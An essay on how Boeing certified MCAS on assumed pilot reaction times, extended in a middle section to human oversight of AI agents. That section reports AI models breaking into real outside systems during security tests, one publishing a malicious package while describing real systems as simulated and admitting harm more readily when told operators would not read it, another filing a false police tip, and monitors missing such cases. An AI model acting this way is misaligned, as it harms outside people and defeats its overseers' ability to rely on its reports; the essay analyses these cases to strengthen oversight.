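Boeing reasoned that a pilot could easily overcome a stabilizer movement of about one degree, which is what a pilot who responded as quickly as Boeing assumed would face. But a full activation moved the stabilizer 2.5 degrees, so a slower pilot would face more than twice as much movement.

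Pilots' response time mattered less before the 2016 redesign. MCAS would reach its original limit of 0.6 degrees before the assumed four seconds had passed, so a slow response might leave the aircraft lower and faster, but no further out of trim. After the redesign, each second of delay up to the ninth added a quarter of a degree.

A separate rule requires manufacturers to show that an aircraft is still controllable when it is out of trim. Boeing met it with the stabilizer 0.6 units too far nose-down, which is how far the pilots' own electric trim moves it in three seconds with the flaps up, at 0.2 degrees per second. MCAS would have moved it 0.8 units in the same time, and a full activation put the aircraft about four times further out of trim than the tested condition. JATR asked the FAA to reconsider the three-second figure for automatic systems that depend on a pilot to notice and stop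 a runaway.

### The ten-second run in the simulator

During Boeing's simulator trials in late 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation and judged the result "catastrophic". According to Boeing's documents, this was because the pilot could not stop the aircraft from exceeding its maximum speed. In a November 1, 2012 email reported by Fortune (2020), one employee told another that "the reaction time was long" and raised the question of the hazard rating.

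Boeing recorded the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, according to the House Transportation Committee. The company told the committee it could find no record of sharing the result with the FAA. Teal said he learned of it only in May 2020, while preparing for his interview. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* explains that Boeing eventually decided pilots could react within four seconds, which was one reason for the "major" rating.

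A hazard assessment has to cover slow responses as well as typical ones. One ten-second run does not show that most pilots would take that long, but this pilot was a specialist working in a simulator where failures were expected. The run also took place before the redesign, when MCAS had much less authority. The result should have led Boeing to test more pilots, and to repeat the tests when it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

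When the committee asked whether the FAA had known about the run, its administrator, Stephen Dickson, did not answer directly but said the FAA had known that an MCAS failure could look like a runaway stabilizer, which pilots are trained to handle. He missed the problem, because training in a procedure helps only once the pilot recognizes that it applies.

### What the simulator left out

Boeing's simulator tests left out the stick shaker and the disagreement alerts that come with a false AOA reading. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to evaluate how pilots respond to an unwanted MCAS movement regardless of the cause, but the cause determines what else the pilots see and hear.

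On both accident flights, the stick shaker started around liftoff, more than a minute before MCAS first activated. By then the crews were already trying to work out why their instruments disagreed. In the simulator, the first and only signs of trouble pointed to the stabilizer.

The FAA's rules already required an analysis of the warnings a crew would receive, the action they would have to take and their ability to detect the fault. The NTSB concluded that neither Boeing's written assessment nor its simulator tests had examined how several alerts together might affect a pilot's choice of procedure.

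JATR members found another difference when they tried Boeing's engineering simulator, which did not reproduce the force needed to turn the manual trim wheel. Anyone who practiced the cutout procedure in the simulator would have found the wheel easy to turn, even at a speed where a pilot in the real aircraft might not be able to move it.

JATR found that Boeing's test pilots in the simulator were also not representative of the pilots who would fly the aircraft for airlines. In the United States, a copilot generally needs 1,500 hours of experience before joining a large airline, while some other authorities accept a commercial license with far fewer hours. The assumption that pilots will act immediately did not account for these differences in experience.

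### Response times on the three flights

The flight recorder data can be compared directly with the four-second assumption, because using the electric trim switches stops MCAS at once. If an activation ran for its full length, nobody used the switches during it.

| Flight | Length of first MCAS activation | First use of trim switches | Use of cutout switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, Denpasar to Jakarta | 10 seconds | After the activation ended | After several activations |
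| Lion Air 610 | 10 seconds | After the activation ended | Never |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302 | 9 seconds | About 12 seconds after it began | About 38 seconds after it began |

None of the three crews, including the one that landed safely, trimmed within four seconds. The NTSB noted that the crews' responses differed from one another and that none matched Boeing's assumptions.

The pilots responded by pulling back on the column, which is what Boeing meant by countering a failure with the flight controls, and at first this worked. The captain of Lion Air 610 also came close to the expected response for several minutes, but he never used the cutout switches.

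The three flights are strong evidence against the assumption, even though they are too few to give a reliable average and two of them were on the same aircraft with the same bad sensor. If 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly, the chance of losing two aircraft in the first three cases would be about 1 in 3,400.

### Where the figures came from

JATR looked for studies that supported the FAA's recognition and reaction times and found none. The three-second reaction time goes back at least to 1968 guidance on autopilots, written when crews watched the autopilot constantly. Modern systems are more reliable, so pilots watch them less closely, and automation can hide a developing failure. According to the guidance, recognition might take longer for some failures, but manufacturers had to justify their figure only if it was shorter than one second. They could therefore use one second for a very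 subtle failure without presenting evidence.

The available research suggested that pilots might not respond in time. In FAA studies, general aviation pilots sometimes took many seconds, and in some cases many minutes, to recognize and deal with malfunctions. Airline pilots have more training, so they may respond faster than the pilots in these studies.

In a NASA experiment published in 2013, Stephen Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams had eighteen airline pilots fly three emergencies that airlines regularly practice: a stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on takeoff. Each pilot faced the emergencies both in the familiar form used in training and in a less predictable form. In the familiar versions, the pilots responded appropriately and in similar ways. When the event was a surprise, they took longer to respond, made more mistakes and varied much more in what they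 did. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* also describes these results.

According to JATR, the pilots' recognition and reaction times were substantially longer than the FAA's figures, even when the pilots expected the event. Casner and his colleagues suggested that predictable training teaches pilots to repeat a response without giving them much practice in recognizing when they need it. Similarly, the crews on the Lion Air flights had a checklist that would have stopped MCAS but did not immediately connect it with what they were seeing.

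The experiment had only 18 participants and did not test a runaway stabilizer, so it can't provide a figure to replace four seconds. It also didn't measure the pilots' physical reactions, which makes it hard to separate startle from surprise. Startle is a reflex to something sudden and intense, such as a loud noise. Surprise comes from an event that conflicts with what the pilot expected, and it may last until the pilot finds an explanation. *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* uses this distinction to design its simulator tests, with sudden, loud or threatening events for startle and rare or puzzling ones for surprise. The accident crews faced both kinds of event, first a stick shaker at liftoff and then an aircraft that kept trimming itself nose-down.

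Chesley Sullenberger, the retired captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, told Congress that the startle factor "is real and it is huge". The House Transportation Committee also cited a 2016 dissertation in which Michael Gillen concluded that pilots need 30 to 60 seconds to recover their full mental abilities after being startled. On flight 302, MCAS activated twice within about 30 seconds. One dissertation is not enough to set a new standard, but the gap between the assumed four seconds and 30 is too large for a certifier to ignore.

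### Automation surprise

Human factors researchers had been studying this kind of confusion for decades. Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings described it in their 1997 handbook chapter *Automation Surprises*. An automation surprise happens when an automated system does something its users did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect, because they misunderstand what it is doing. Pilots of the first highly computerized airliners often asked what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next.

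Sarter and Woods found that surprises are most likely when a system acts without an immediate instruction, its users do not fully understand how it works, and it gives them weak feedback about what it is doing. MCAS met all three conditions on the Lion Air flights. It activated by itself, Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual, and no light or message showed that it was active. The trim wheel did turn, but it also turns during normal manual flight when the older speed trim system is working, which may be why the crew that landed in Jakarta was slow to notice the problem.

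Other parts of the theory fit less well. Many of the classic cases involve pilots who misunderstand what their selected autopilot mode will do, or who do not notice that the mode has changed. MCAS had no mode to select, and it was acting on false data. Some of the feedback was also strong. The column became very heavy, which made it clear to the pilots that something was wrong but not what was causing it.

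The Ethiopian crew had more information because, after the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA had described repeated nose-down trim to pilots and told them to use the cutout switches, though neither named MCAS. The first officer suggested the switches within about half a minute. The automatic throttle is a better example of automation surprise on that flight, since it stopped receiving valid commands without any explicit warning to the crew.

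Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, argued that the FAA's instructions were insufficient. They listed many possible symptoms without explaining how MCAS used the sensor, and those symptoms differed from the signs of an ordinary runaway stabilizer. This would explain how a crew could know which switches to use but not understand enough to use them at the right time.

### The dispute over the pilots

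The writer and pilot William Langewiesche made the best-known case against the crews in *What Really Brought Down the Boeing 737 Max?*, published in *The New York Times Magazine* in September 2019. He criticized Boeing's design but argued that the failure was a kind of runaway trim that competent pilots should have been able to handle. In his view, both crews lacked airmanship, the judgment and feel for flying needed when procedures and automation are not enough. He blamed this partly on fast-growing airlines that trained pilots to follow routines. At a hearing in May 2019, Sam Graves, the senior Republican on the House Transportation Committee, had said that pilots trained in the United States would have coped.

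Evidence supports parts of this criticism. In its report on the Lion Air crash, KNKT listed weaknesses in manual flying, communication and the use of checklists among the contributing factors, and found that some had already appeared in the pilots' training. Another Lion Air crew had survived the same fault the night before the crash. The Ethiopian crew did not reduce thrust as their aircraft passed its maximum speed.

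However, the surviving crew is a weaker comparison than it seems because a third, off-duty pilot was in the cockpit. Bloomberg reported in March 2019 that he worked out what was wrong and told the crew how to disable the trim motor. He did not have to fly the aircraft, answer the radio or read a checklist at the same time.

Experience alone does not explain the outcomes either. The first officer of flight 302 had about 360 hours of flying time, but the first officer who was flying Lion Air 610 when it crashed had more than 5,000.

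The official investigators also disagreed. The EAIB's final report, released in December 2022, named the repeated nose-down commands from MCAS as the most probable cause of the Ethiopian crash and described them as unrecoverable. Its contributing factors concerned the design, the certification and Boeing's training, and included no crew errors.

The NTSB published its objections within days. It agreed that MCAS belonged in the probable cause but wanted to add the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and failure to manage engine thrust. It said the crew could have recovered by following the procedures that existed at the time, and that Ethiopian Airlines had not made sure its pilots were ready to use the instructions issued after the Lion Air crash.

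France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, which had read the aircraft's flight recorders, raised similar objections in January 2023. It put more weight on the period before MCAS activated. The crew had not carried out the procedures for a stall warning or unreliable airspeed, and the captain had repeatedly tried to engage the autopilot while the stick shaker was active.

EAIB's account is incomplete. The recorder data show that the aircraft would have been much easier to control if the crew had used the electric trim for longer before the cutout and had used less thrust. The crew's use of trim is harder to fault, though, because the FAA's instructions told pilots that they *could* use electric trim to relieve the column forces before moving the switches to cutout, not that they had to. JATR later asked the FAA to make sure the procedure put enough emphasis on trimming first, and to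 consider that crews might use the switches too early, as the Ethiopian crew did.

The NTSB's objections are also compatible with its earlier criticism of Boeing, because a crew can make serious mistakes in an aircraft that should never have demanded so much of them. When it published its 2019 recommendations, the NTSB stressed that they did not analyze the accident pilots' actions. Accident investigators consider whether a particular crew could have saved their aircraft, while certification has to establish how often the full range of crews who will fly the design would fail to save it.

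Sullenberger made this case in a letter replying to Langewiesche. He agreed that poor training and inexperience were problems worldwide, but said they did not excuse the design, which he called a "death trap". He had flown the accident scenarios in a simulator, and wrote that they did not look like a classic runaway stabilizer. They started as confusing problems with airspeed and altitude, which hid what MCAS was doing.

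Langewiesche's argument about airmanship makes Boeing's assumptions harder to defend. If many airlines employ pilots who struggle without automation, a manufacturer that sells aircraft to those airlines has to design for those pilots. Pilots outside the accident crews also had difficulty. In January 2020 Boeing recommended simulator training for all 737 MAX pilots, a decision that *The New York Times* linked to simulator tests in which pilots had not used the right emergency procedures.

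### What regulators now ask for

In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA, which cover four kinds of work:

- **Existing assessments:** Require Boeing, for the 737 MAX, and manufacturers of other US-certified airliners to revisit assessments that rely on an immediate pilot response. They should consider every alert that might accompany the failure, and improve the design, procedures or training where necessary.
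- **Other countries:** Tell foreign regulators about the problem and encourage them to check their own processes.
- **Evidence about pilots:** Develop reliable methods for validating assumptions about pilots' responses, then make them part of certification.
- **Help with diagnosis:** Develop standards for cockpit systems that show pilots which action matters most when several alerts appear together, then require such systems.

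JATR said manufacturers should justify the recognition and reaction times for each failure with more specific evidence, taking into account everything else happening in the cockpit. It said test pilots should then wait the full validated time before starting to recover.

In a presentation, the FAA (2021) said it would implement all of the 737 MAX recommendations together with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020. According to the text on govinfo, the US government's publishing service, the act requires an applicant for a new or amended certificate to show that its design uses realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond. Test data, analysis or other technical validation must support those assumptions, which must also reflect the scientific consensus among human factors experts.

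This requirement was missing when Boeing certified MCAS. It takes effect only on the day after the FAA issues regulations under another section of the act, so the law did not immediately change what manufacturers had to prove.

The FAA now also requires the boards that decide what training a new aircraft needs to include airline pilots with varying levels of experience, as FLYING's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations* reports. This should make the results more representative. However, these boards assess training and do not set hazard grades, so a manufacturer could still base a grade on the reactions of its own test pilots unless another rule prevents it.

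A working group of the General Aviation Manufacturers Association reviewed the recommendations made after the crashes and produced 15 of its own, on subjects including response times and the choice of representative pilots (GAMA, 2023). A later guide, GAMA (2024), describes a way to predict crew errors in which analysts state their assumptions, break the crew's work into tasks and identify the mistakes pilots could make in each. According to FlightGlobal, the European regulator EASA has acknowledged in a rule proposal that crews may not behave as certification assumes, and that this could invalidate a safety assessment.

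Better estimates of response time will help, but limiting the automated system's authority is more dependable. The redesigned MCAS cannot overpower the control column, so a pilot who takes 12 or even 30 seconds to react can still control the aircraft.

Even without a reliable figure for pilots' reaction time, a certifier can test how much a design depends on quick reactions by doubling the assumed time, then assuming no response, and checking whether the hazard grade changes. For the original MCAS, doubling the time from four seconds to eight would have put the stabilizer about 2.2 degrees out of position, close to the full 2.5. With no response, the grade would have gone from major to catastrophic.

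## Relying on people to stop an AI agent

Boeing counted on pilots to stop a false MCAS activation without measuring how often they would succeed. The developer of an AI agent also relies on people when it lists human intervention as a safeguard. If people stop 99 of every 100 harmful actions, the agent can attempt 100 times as many as it could without them and cause the same amount of harm.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents while they run, because nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take. Testing before release will therefore miss some failures, and checking the agent's finished work will miss others. This is a strong argument for supervision, but it doesn't establish that supervision works. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) points out that people have to be able to find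 unwanted behavior and react to it effectively.

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their agents had acted outside their intended bounds. Most of the known cases happened during the companies' own tests, when people had good reason to watch closely.

### Four break-ins during security tests

Before Anthropic releases a Claude model, it measures how well the model can attack computer systems. One common test is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine to retrieve hidden data. In four of these exercises, Claude models broke into the real systems of outside organizations.

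Irregular, a company that builds such tests for AI developers, had supplied all four. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack, and the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public versions.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three cases on July 30. In September, Anthropic added the fourth in a much longer analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*:

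- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It did this in four separate runs and reached several hundred rows of live data.
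- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into an unrelated company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the system was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried to abandon its task and could not.

The runs each lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Anyone following them live would have had far more time to react than the pilots did, but nobody intervened. Anthropic found the first three cases on July 24, the day after it began a review prompted by a similar disclosure from OpenAI. The earliest of the three dated from April. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed anything.

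That review covered about 141,000 test runs but missed the fourth case, which happened in January and was discovered in August. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records of model activity and found nothing else as serious.

### How Claude Mythos 5 discounted the evidence

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models had received false information about the internet. In September, it withdrew much of that defense. It now thought the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favored continuing and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It also said it should have been slower to infer what Claude believed from what Claude wrote.

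The main evidence comes from the Mythos 5 run. Researchers took each piece of information the model had received from outside systems and showed it in isolation to separate copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. In its written reasoning during the original run, the model clearly recognized this for only three pieces (about 1%), described 72% as part of a simulation, and did not address the question for the other 27%.

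The researchers also paused the recorded run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect anyone real. The share of answers in which it acknowledged this possibility fell from about 88% just after it settled on its plan to close to zero by the time it published the package.

This result matters for human oversight because an obvious way to supervise an agent is to ask it what it is doing. A supervisor who asked early would probably have been warned, while one who asked just before the harm would have been reassured. The model was also about twice as likely to admit possible harm (27% against 13%) when the researchers described the question as a private note that its operators would not read.

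When the researchers added signs that the internet was real, the model was more likely to describe it as real, but its behavior did not clearly change. Telling the model plainly that a particular system was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route, but in 22% of the trials it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

Reminders worked only briefly. The model stopped in 90% of trials when a message restating the task's limits was the last thing it received before its next action, but in 40% when three of its own turns came in between.

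These experiments are limited because other AI models did much of the grading and the researchers replayed only parts of the run. Mythos 5 also performed worse than other Claude models. In a simulated exercise that it could solve only by going out of bounds, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But 30% is still far too high for a supervisor to assume that a newer agent will stop by itself.

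### Cases at other companies, and outside the exercises

Meta and Google had similar incidents. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Reuters, 2026) reports that a Meta model exploited a security flaw in another company's service after Irregular, which was running the test, accidentally gave it internet access. Irregular told Reuters it was the same problem that Anthropic had already disclosed. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Google confirmed Gemini models had broken into three companies' servers in May, also during a test run by Irregular. The models reportedly took no information.

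Three developers were therefore exposed through the same outside company. This resembles the common-cause failure on the 737 MAX, where one vane fed several systems. A certifier would have been wrong to count each developer's test environment as an independent safeguard.

A false statement about internet access does not explain every case. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a security exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations.

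Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases outside attack exercises in which Claude ran commands on outside servers, submitted a sensitive form, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged these actions much less severe than the earlier break-ins and said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

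On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. It wrote in a police tip form that it had seen someone matching the description near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page contained no description of the killer.

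Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police on October 7, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The tip had gone to spam and never reached homicide investigators. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

Claude's instructions had prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. Whoever wrote them had tried to list the dangerous actions and left one out. A list of permitted actions would have been safer, because anything the author forgot would have been forbidden.

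### Where the comparison with MCAS holds

The closest parallel is between MCAS and the four break-ins:

| | MCAS on the accident flights | Claude models in the four break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | A vane reading showed the aircraft close to a stall. | The instructions said there was no internet access. |
| Contrary evidence | The other vane read normally, but MCAS did not use it. | The models received many signs that the systems were real. Most of them continued anyway. |
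| Source of the action | Boeing's requirements specified nose-down trim. | Anthropic asked for a break-in, but no document specified attacks on outsiders. |
| Effect of a correction | Pilot trim stopped MCAS, which could start again five seconds later. | In replays, a reminder stopped Mythos 5 much less often after a few turns. |
| What people knew | The crews felt the nose drop but did not know the cause. | Anthropic knew nothing for between one week and several months. |

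The one-week figure in the last row is a guess, because Anthropic has dated only the earliest cases. It found at least one April case in July and a January case in August.

The differences between MCAS and an AI agent make it harder to rely on people to stop the agent. Boeing could fix much of the MCAS problem by giving the software the second vane's reading, but the Claude models already had better information and discounted it. An engineer could also read the MCAS requirements and work out what the software would do when a sensor failed, but no specification for Mythos 5 would have shown that it would publish a malicious package. Nobody could therefore have written a checklist for stopping it, whereas the 737 pilots had one that would have worked.

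### How well people catch an agent's mistakes

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tested how 36 people oversaw AI agents whose code could contain silent defects, which produce no obvious error. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but they did not run the check that could have revealed such a defect. They also misread some of the results. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially.

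Suppose an agent writes a program that converts prices between currencies but uses last month's exchange rates. A reviewer can run it, get a plausible price and approve it. Running it ten more times would make the reviewer more confident without revealing the mistake. The reviewer would find it only by comparing the results with today's rates.

To prove that oversight works, a developer therefore has to count the mistakes reviewers caught. Showing that they opened the files, ran tests and felt confident isn't enough. The developer of an agent that handles payments or medical records can't get that count from a study of 36 people checking code, and other research offers limited help. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most work on the subject either uses artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual.

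Another concern is approval fatigue, in which people who receive many permission requests stop reading them carefully. Anthropic reported in a March 2026 post that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of permission requests. That rate is consistent with approval fatigue but doesn't prove it, since most of the requests may have been harmless.

Anthropic's February 2026 analysis of how people use agents is similarly ambiguous. New users let Claude Code act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Some may have become careless, while others may have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble.

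Rare mistakes are especially easy to miss. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task like screening airport baggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1 image in 100 did. Reading an agent's actions is a different task, but harmful actions may be much rarer than 1 in 100.

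### A hypothetical agent with 10,000 actions a day

Consider a hypothetical agent that takes 10,000 actions a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. It attempts one harmful action a day on average, and the time between those that get past the reviewers is:

days between missed actions = 1 ÷ (1 − share that reviewers catch)

| Share caught | One harmful action gets through every | Number per year |
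|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 days | About 4 |
| 90% | 10 days | About 37 |
| 60% | 2.5 days | 146 |

The agent is equally reliable in all three rows, but the result varies fortyfold depending on how effective the developer assumes its reviewers are. Boeing's assumptions about pilots similarly determined the hazard grade for MCAS.

One reviewer reading every action in an eight-hour shift would have less than three seconds for each, compared with the four seconds Boeing allowed pilots to recognize and counter a single failure. A reviewer who approved everything without looking would still be right 99.99% of the time, so overall accuracy would be almost useless as a measure of safety.

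The developer could instead send only the riskiest 5% of actions for review, which would give the reviewer almost a minute for each. But if that 5% included only 80% of the harmful actions, and the reviewer caught 90% of those, the reviewer would catch 72% of all harmful actions, and one would get through about every three and a half days.

### What would justify the credit

A developer can measure how often reviewers catch dangerous actions by planting harmless imitations of them in the reviewers' normal work. If the reviewers catch all of the first 300, the developer can be 95% confident that they miss no more than about 1% of actions like those.

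The test is hard to keep realistic. Planting all 300 harmful-looking actions in one day would raise their share from 1 in 10,000 to about 3 in 100, and reviewers would soon expect them, much as Boeing's test pilots expected failures in the simulator. Planting one a day would be more realistic but would take 300 days, by which time the developer would probably have changed the model. A lower claim of roughly 90% would be easier to support, because it would require only about 30 catches without a miss.

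The reviewers should be the people who will do the job, with their usual workload. They should also see the explanations the agent would give for its actions, including wrong ones. Leaving out the explanations would repeat Boeing's mistake of testing pilots without the stick shaker and the other alerts.

The test should count an action as caught only if the reviewer stops it before it does harm. Outside systems installed the Mythos 5 package within about an hour, so a reviewer who found the problem in the records the next morning would have been too late to prevent those installations.

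Without results like these, a certifier should not lower its risk estimate to account for human intervention. People may still stop some harmful actions, but the rest of the design should be acceptable even if they don't.

### Automatic limits, and how they fail

An automatic limit can check every action before it takes effect, and it doesn't get tired. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier, a model trained to recognize dangerous behavior, that blocks an action, ends the task and alerts a person. Developers can test a limit thousands of times in the time it takes to test a human reviewer once.

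Anthropic checked whether its automatic systems would have caught the three break-ins it studied in depth. Its new live monitors caught the behavior reliably. The security classifiers on its public Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked all three incidents, and the classifiers that let Claude Code work without individual approvals would have blocked two. Anthropic believes that cutting off the internet as planned would have prevented all three.

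But that last safeguard was already supposed to be in place. The test environments had an automatic limit, but someone configured it wrongly and nobody noticed for months. A correctly configured limit can also fail. Reuters reports that in the OpenAI case in July, an agent reached the internet through a previously unknown vulnerability.

Monitors can also make the same mistake as the agent. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on that reasoning and treated the environment as simulated. A human reviewer who relied on the same reasoning could easily have done the same.

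The favorable results also come from incidents that Anthropic already knew about. In its March post on Claude Code, the company reported that its classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Many reviewers would probably miss more, but that rate is too high for the classifier to be the only protection against serious harm.

These failures are a reason to use several safeguards and to measure them together. If an automatic limit in the hypothetical example blocked 90% of harmful actions and reviewers caught 60% of the rest, one harmful action would get through every 25 days. If the actions that get past the limit also tend to be harder for people to spot, so that reviewers catch only 20% of them, one would get through every 12 or 13 days.

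The simplest limits are the easiest to check. Before a test begins, an engineer can try to reach an outside website from inside the environment, which would probably have exposed the open connection in the Irregular exercises. Ordinary software can also hold a few hard-to-undo actions until a person approves them. MCAS kept moving the stabilizer unless a pilot intervened, so a slow response made the danger worse. If an agent's large payments need approval, a slow response only delays them.

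## Telling operators what the automation does

The designer of an automated system has to decide how much to tell the people who are expected to stop it. Boeing decided that 737 MAX pilots should know how to stop unwanted trim but did not need to know that MCAS existed. This suited the commercial goal of selling the MAX as an aircraft that existing 737 pilots could fly without simulator training.

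### How the FAA decides what pilots must learn

Pilots who fly the 737 Next Generation (NG), the model before the MAX, don't have to qualify on the new aircraft from scratch. They take "differences training", which covers only what has changed. The FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group (AEG) sets the minimum for US airlines. Its staff look at how crews will operate the aircraft, while separate FAA engineers certify the design. The manufacturer gives the group a list of differences and proposes a course. A board of pilots then flies the aircraft, evaluates the course and chooses one of five levels:

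| Level | Type of difference | Minimum training |
|---|---|---|
| A | Pilots should know about it, but it hardly affects how they operate the aircraft. | Reading, such as a bulletin or marked pages of a manual, with no test |
| B | Procedures change slightly. | A lecture, video or computer lesson, followed by a test that can be a self-test |
| C | Pilots have to practice using a system. | A training device that reproduces the system |
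| D | The difference affects how pilots fly maneuvers. | A device that can simulate those maneuvers |
| E | Pilots need realistic practice to gain or keep a skill. | A full flight simulator or the aircraft itself |

In August 2016 the board provisionally chose Level B training for the 737 MAX, which meant computer lessons that the FAA estimated would take about two hours. Lessons like these can explain a new display or switch, but they give pilots no practice in recognizing a failure or holding a heavy control column.

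### Why Boeing made Level B a design goal

Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that Level B differences training was "a design objective". In May 2013 he emailed senior colleagues a list of 14 open issues, including keeping differences training at Level B and to 16 hours or less. He named an autopilot change caused by MCAS as one of the concerns. In 2020 he told the committee that he did not recall MCAS ever being a concern for training.

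In December 2011, before it applied to certify the aircraft, Boeing agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million for each MAX delivered if Southwest's pilots could not fly the NG and the MAX interchangeably. In a separate clause, it agreed to cover training costs beyond 10 hours if the FAA required longer training or a simulator.

The committee calculated that a simulator requirement would have cost Boeing nearly $400 million under this contract. That is probably too high, because it appears to include 115 aircraft that Southwest only had an option to buy. Without them, the total is about $280 million. The committee also assumed that requiring a simulator would by itself have stopped pilots from flying both models. But even the lower figure was a strong incentive, and it covered only one airline.

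Simulators were also scarce. In January 2020, American Airlines had one 737 MAX simulator for 4,200 pilots. If it ran 20 hours a day, with two pilots in each three-hour session, training them all would take 315 days.

The goal of Level B training influenced what Boeing's staff wrote for pilots. In July 2014 Mark Forkner, who later became Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, advised a colleague to describe a trimming technique in a checklist as a basic, intuitive skill. The colleague worried that it was no longer intuitive for younger pilots or those who relied on automation. Forkner agreed that this was probably true but said the Level B requirement had left them no choice.

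Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the 737 MAX program, said the real purpose was safety. A pilot may fly an NG in the morning and a MAX in the afternoon, and is less likely to make a mistake if the two aircraft handle alike. This is a good reason to make them similar, but it doesn't justify promising a level of training before the FAA has evaluated them. In July 2014, two years before the FAA's decision, Boeing announced in a press release that NG pilots would not need a simulator course.

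After certification, Boeing also discouraged airlines from giving pilots more than the minimum training. In June 2017 Forkner complained to a colleague that Lion Air might need simulator training to fly the MAX, and called the airline's staff "idiots". The committee found that he persuaded one airline, whose name is redacted in the released emails, not to require simulator sessions.

A simulator session in 2017 might not have prepared pilots for MCAS, because Boeing had already removed MCAS from the manuals. JATR found that even the full course for pilots new to the 737 MAX, which included a runaway stabilizer, did not specifically teach how the force needed to trim by hand changes with speed.

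### How Boeing removed MCAS from the manual

In 2013, Boeing employees discussed whether to stop using the name MCAS outside the company, partly because of cost. The entry in Boeing's tracking database began, "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost," and mentioned manuals and training. An early design had a separate cockpit light to show that MCAS had failed to activate, but Boeing used the existing speed trim warning light instead. Pilots would have learned from the separate light that MCAS existed, although it would not have warned them of a false activation.

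Some airline staff did learn about MCAS. In July 2014, Forkner and a colleague gave Southwest a 75-page presentation on crew training that included two slides on the original, weaker version of the system. The information did not reach Southwest's pilots, whose union later sued Boeing over the omission.

In early 2016 the draft Flight Crew Operations Manual, which explains the aircraft's systems and procedures to pilots, still described MCAS. On March 30, a few hours after Boeing approved the stronger version, Forkner emailed the FAA asking to remove the description. He wrote that MCAS was "completely transparent to the flight crew", meaning that pilots would not notice it, and that it operated far outside normal flight. This described the original MCAS reasonably well, but it was wrong for the new version, which could activate in ordinary flight after a single false reading.

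The FAA agreed to the removal. JATR found that no formal process required specialists in certification, operations, maintenance and human factors to approve it. Under FAA rules, operating procedures belong in the Airplane Flight Manual, which the agency has to approve. But FAA guidance allowed Boeing to put most of them in the operations manual, which Boeing could change without FAA approval.

In November 2016, after a simulator session, Forkner told a colleague in an instant message that MCAS was now active at low speed. He added that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". His lawyer later said the simulator had not been working properly. In January 2017 Forkner asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the table of differences between the two aircraft as well.

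### What the training evaluators did not know

In May 2015 the AEG's manager wrote that Boeing's plan to do without a simulator was wrong, and listed six new systems that might require more than Level B training. MCAS was not among them. The FAA was also concerned that many small changes could together justify a higher level. Boeing replied that its earlier projects set no precedent for considering the combined effect and that FAA guidance did not require it. The FAA accepted that answer in January 2016, two months before the MCAS redesign.

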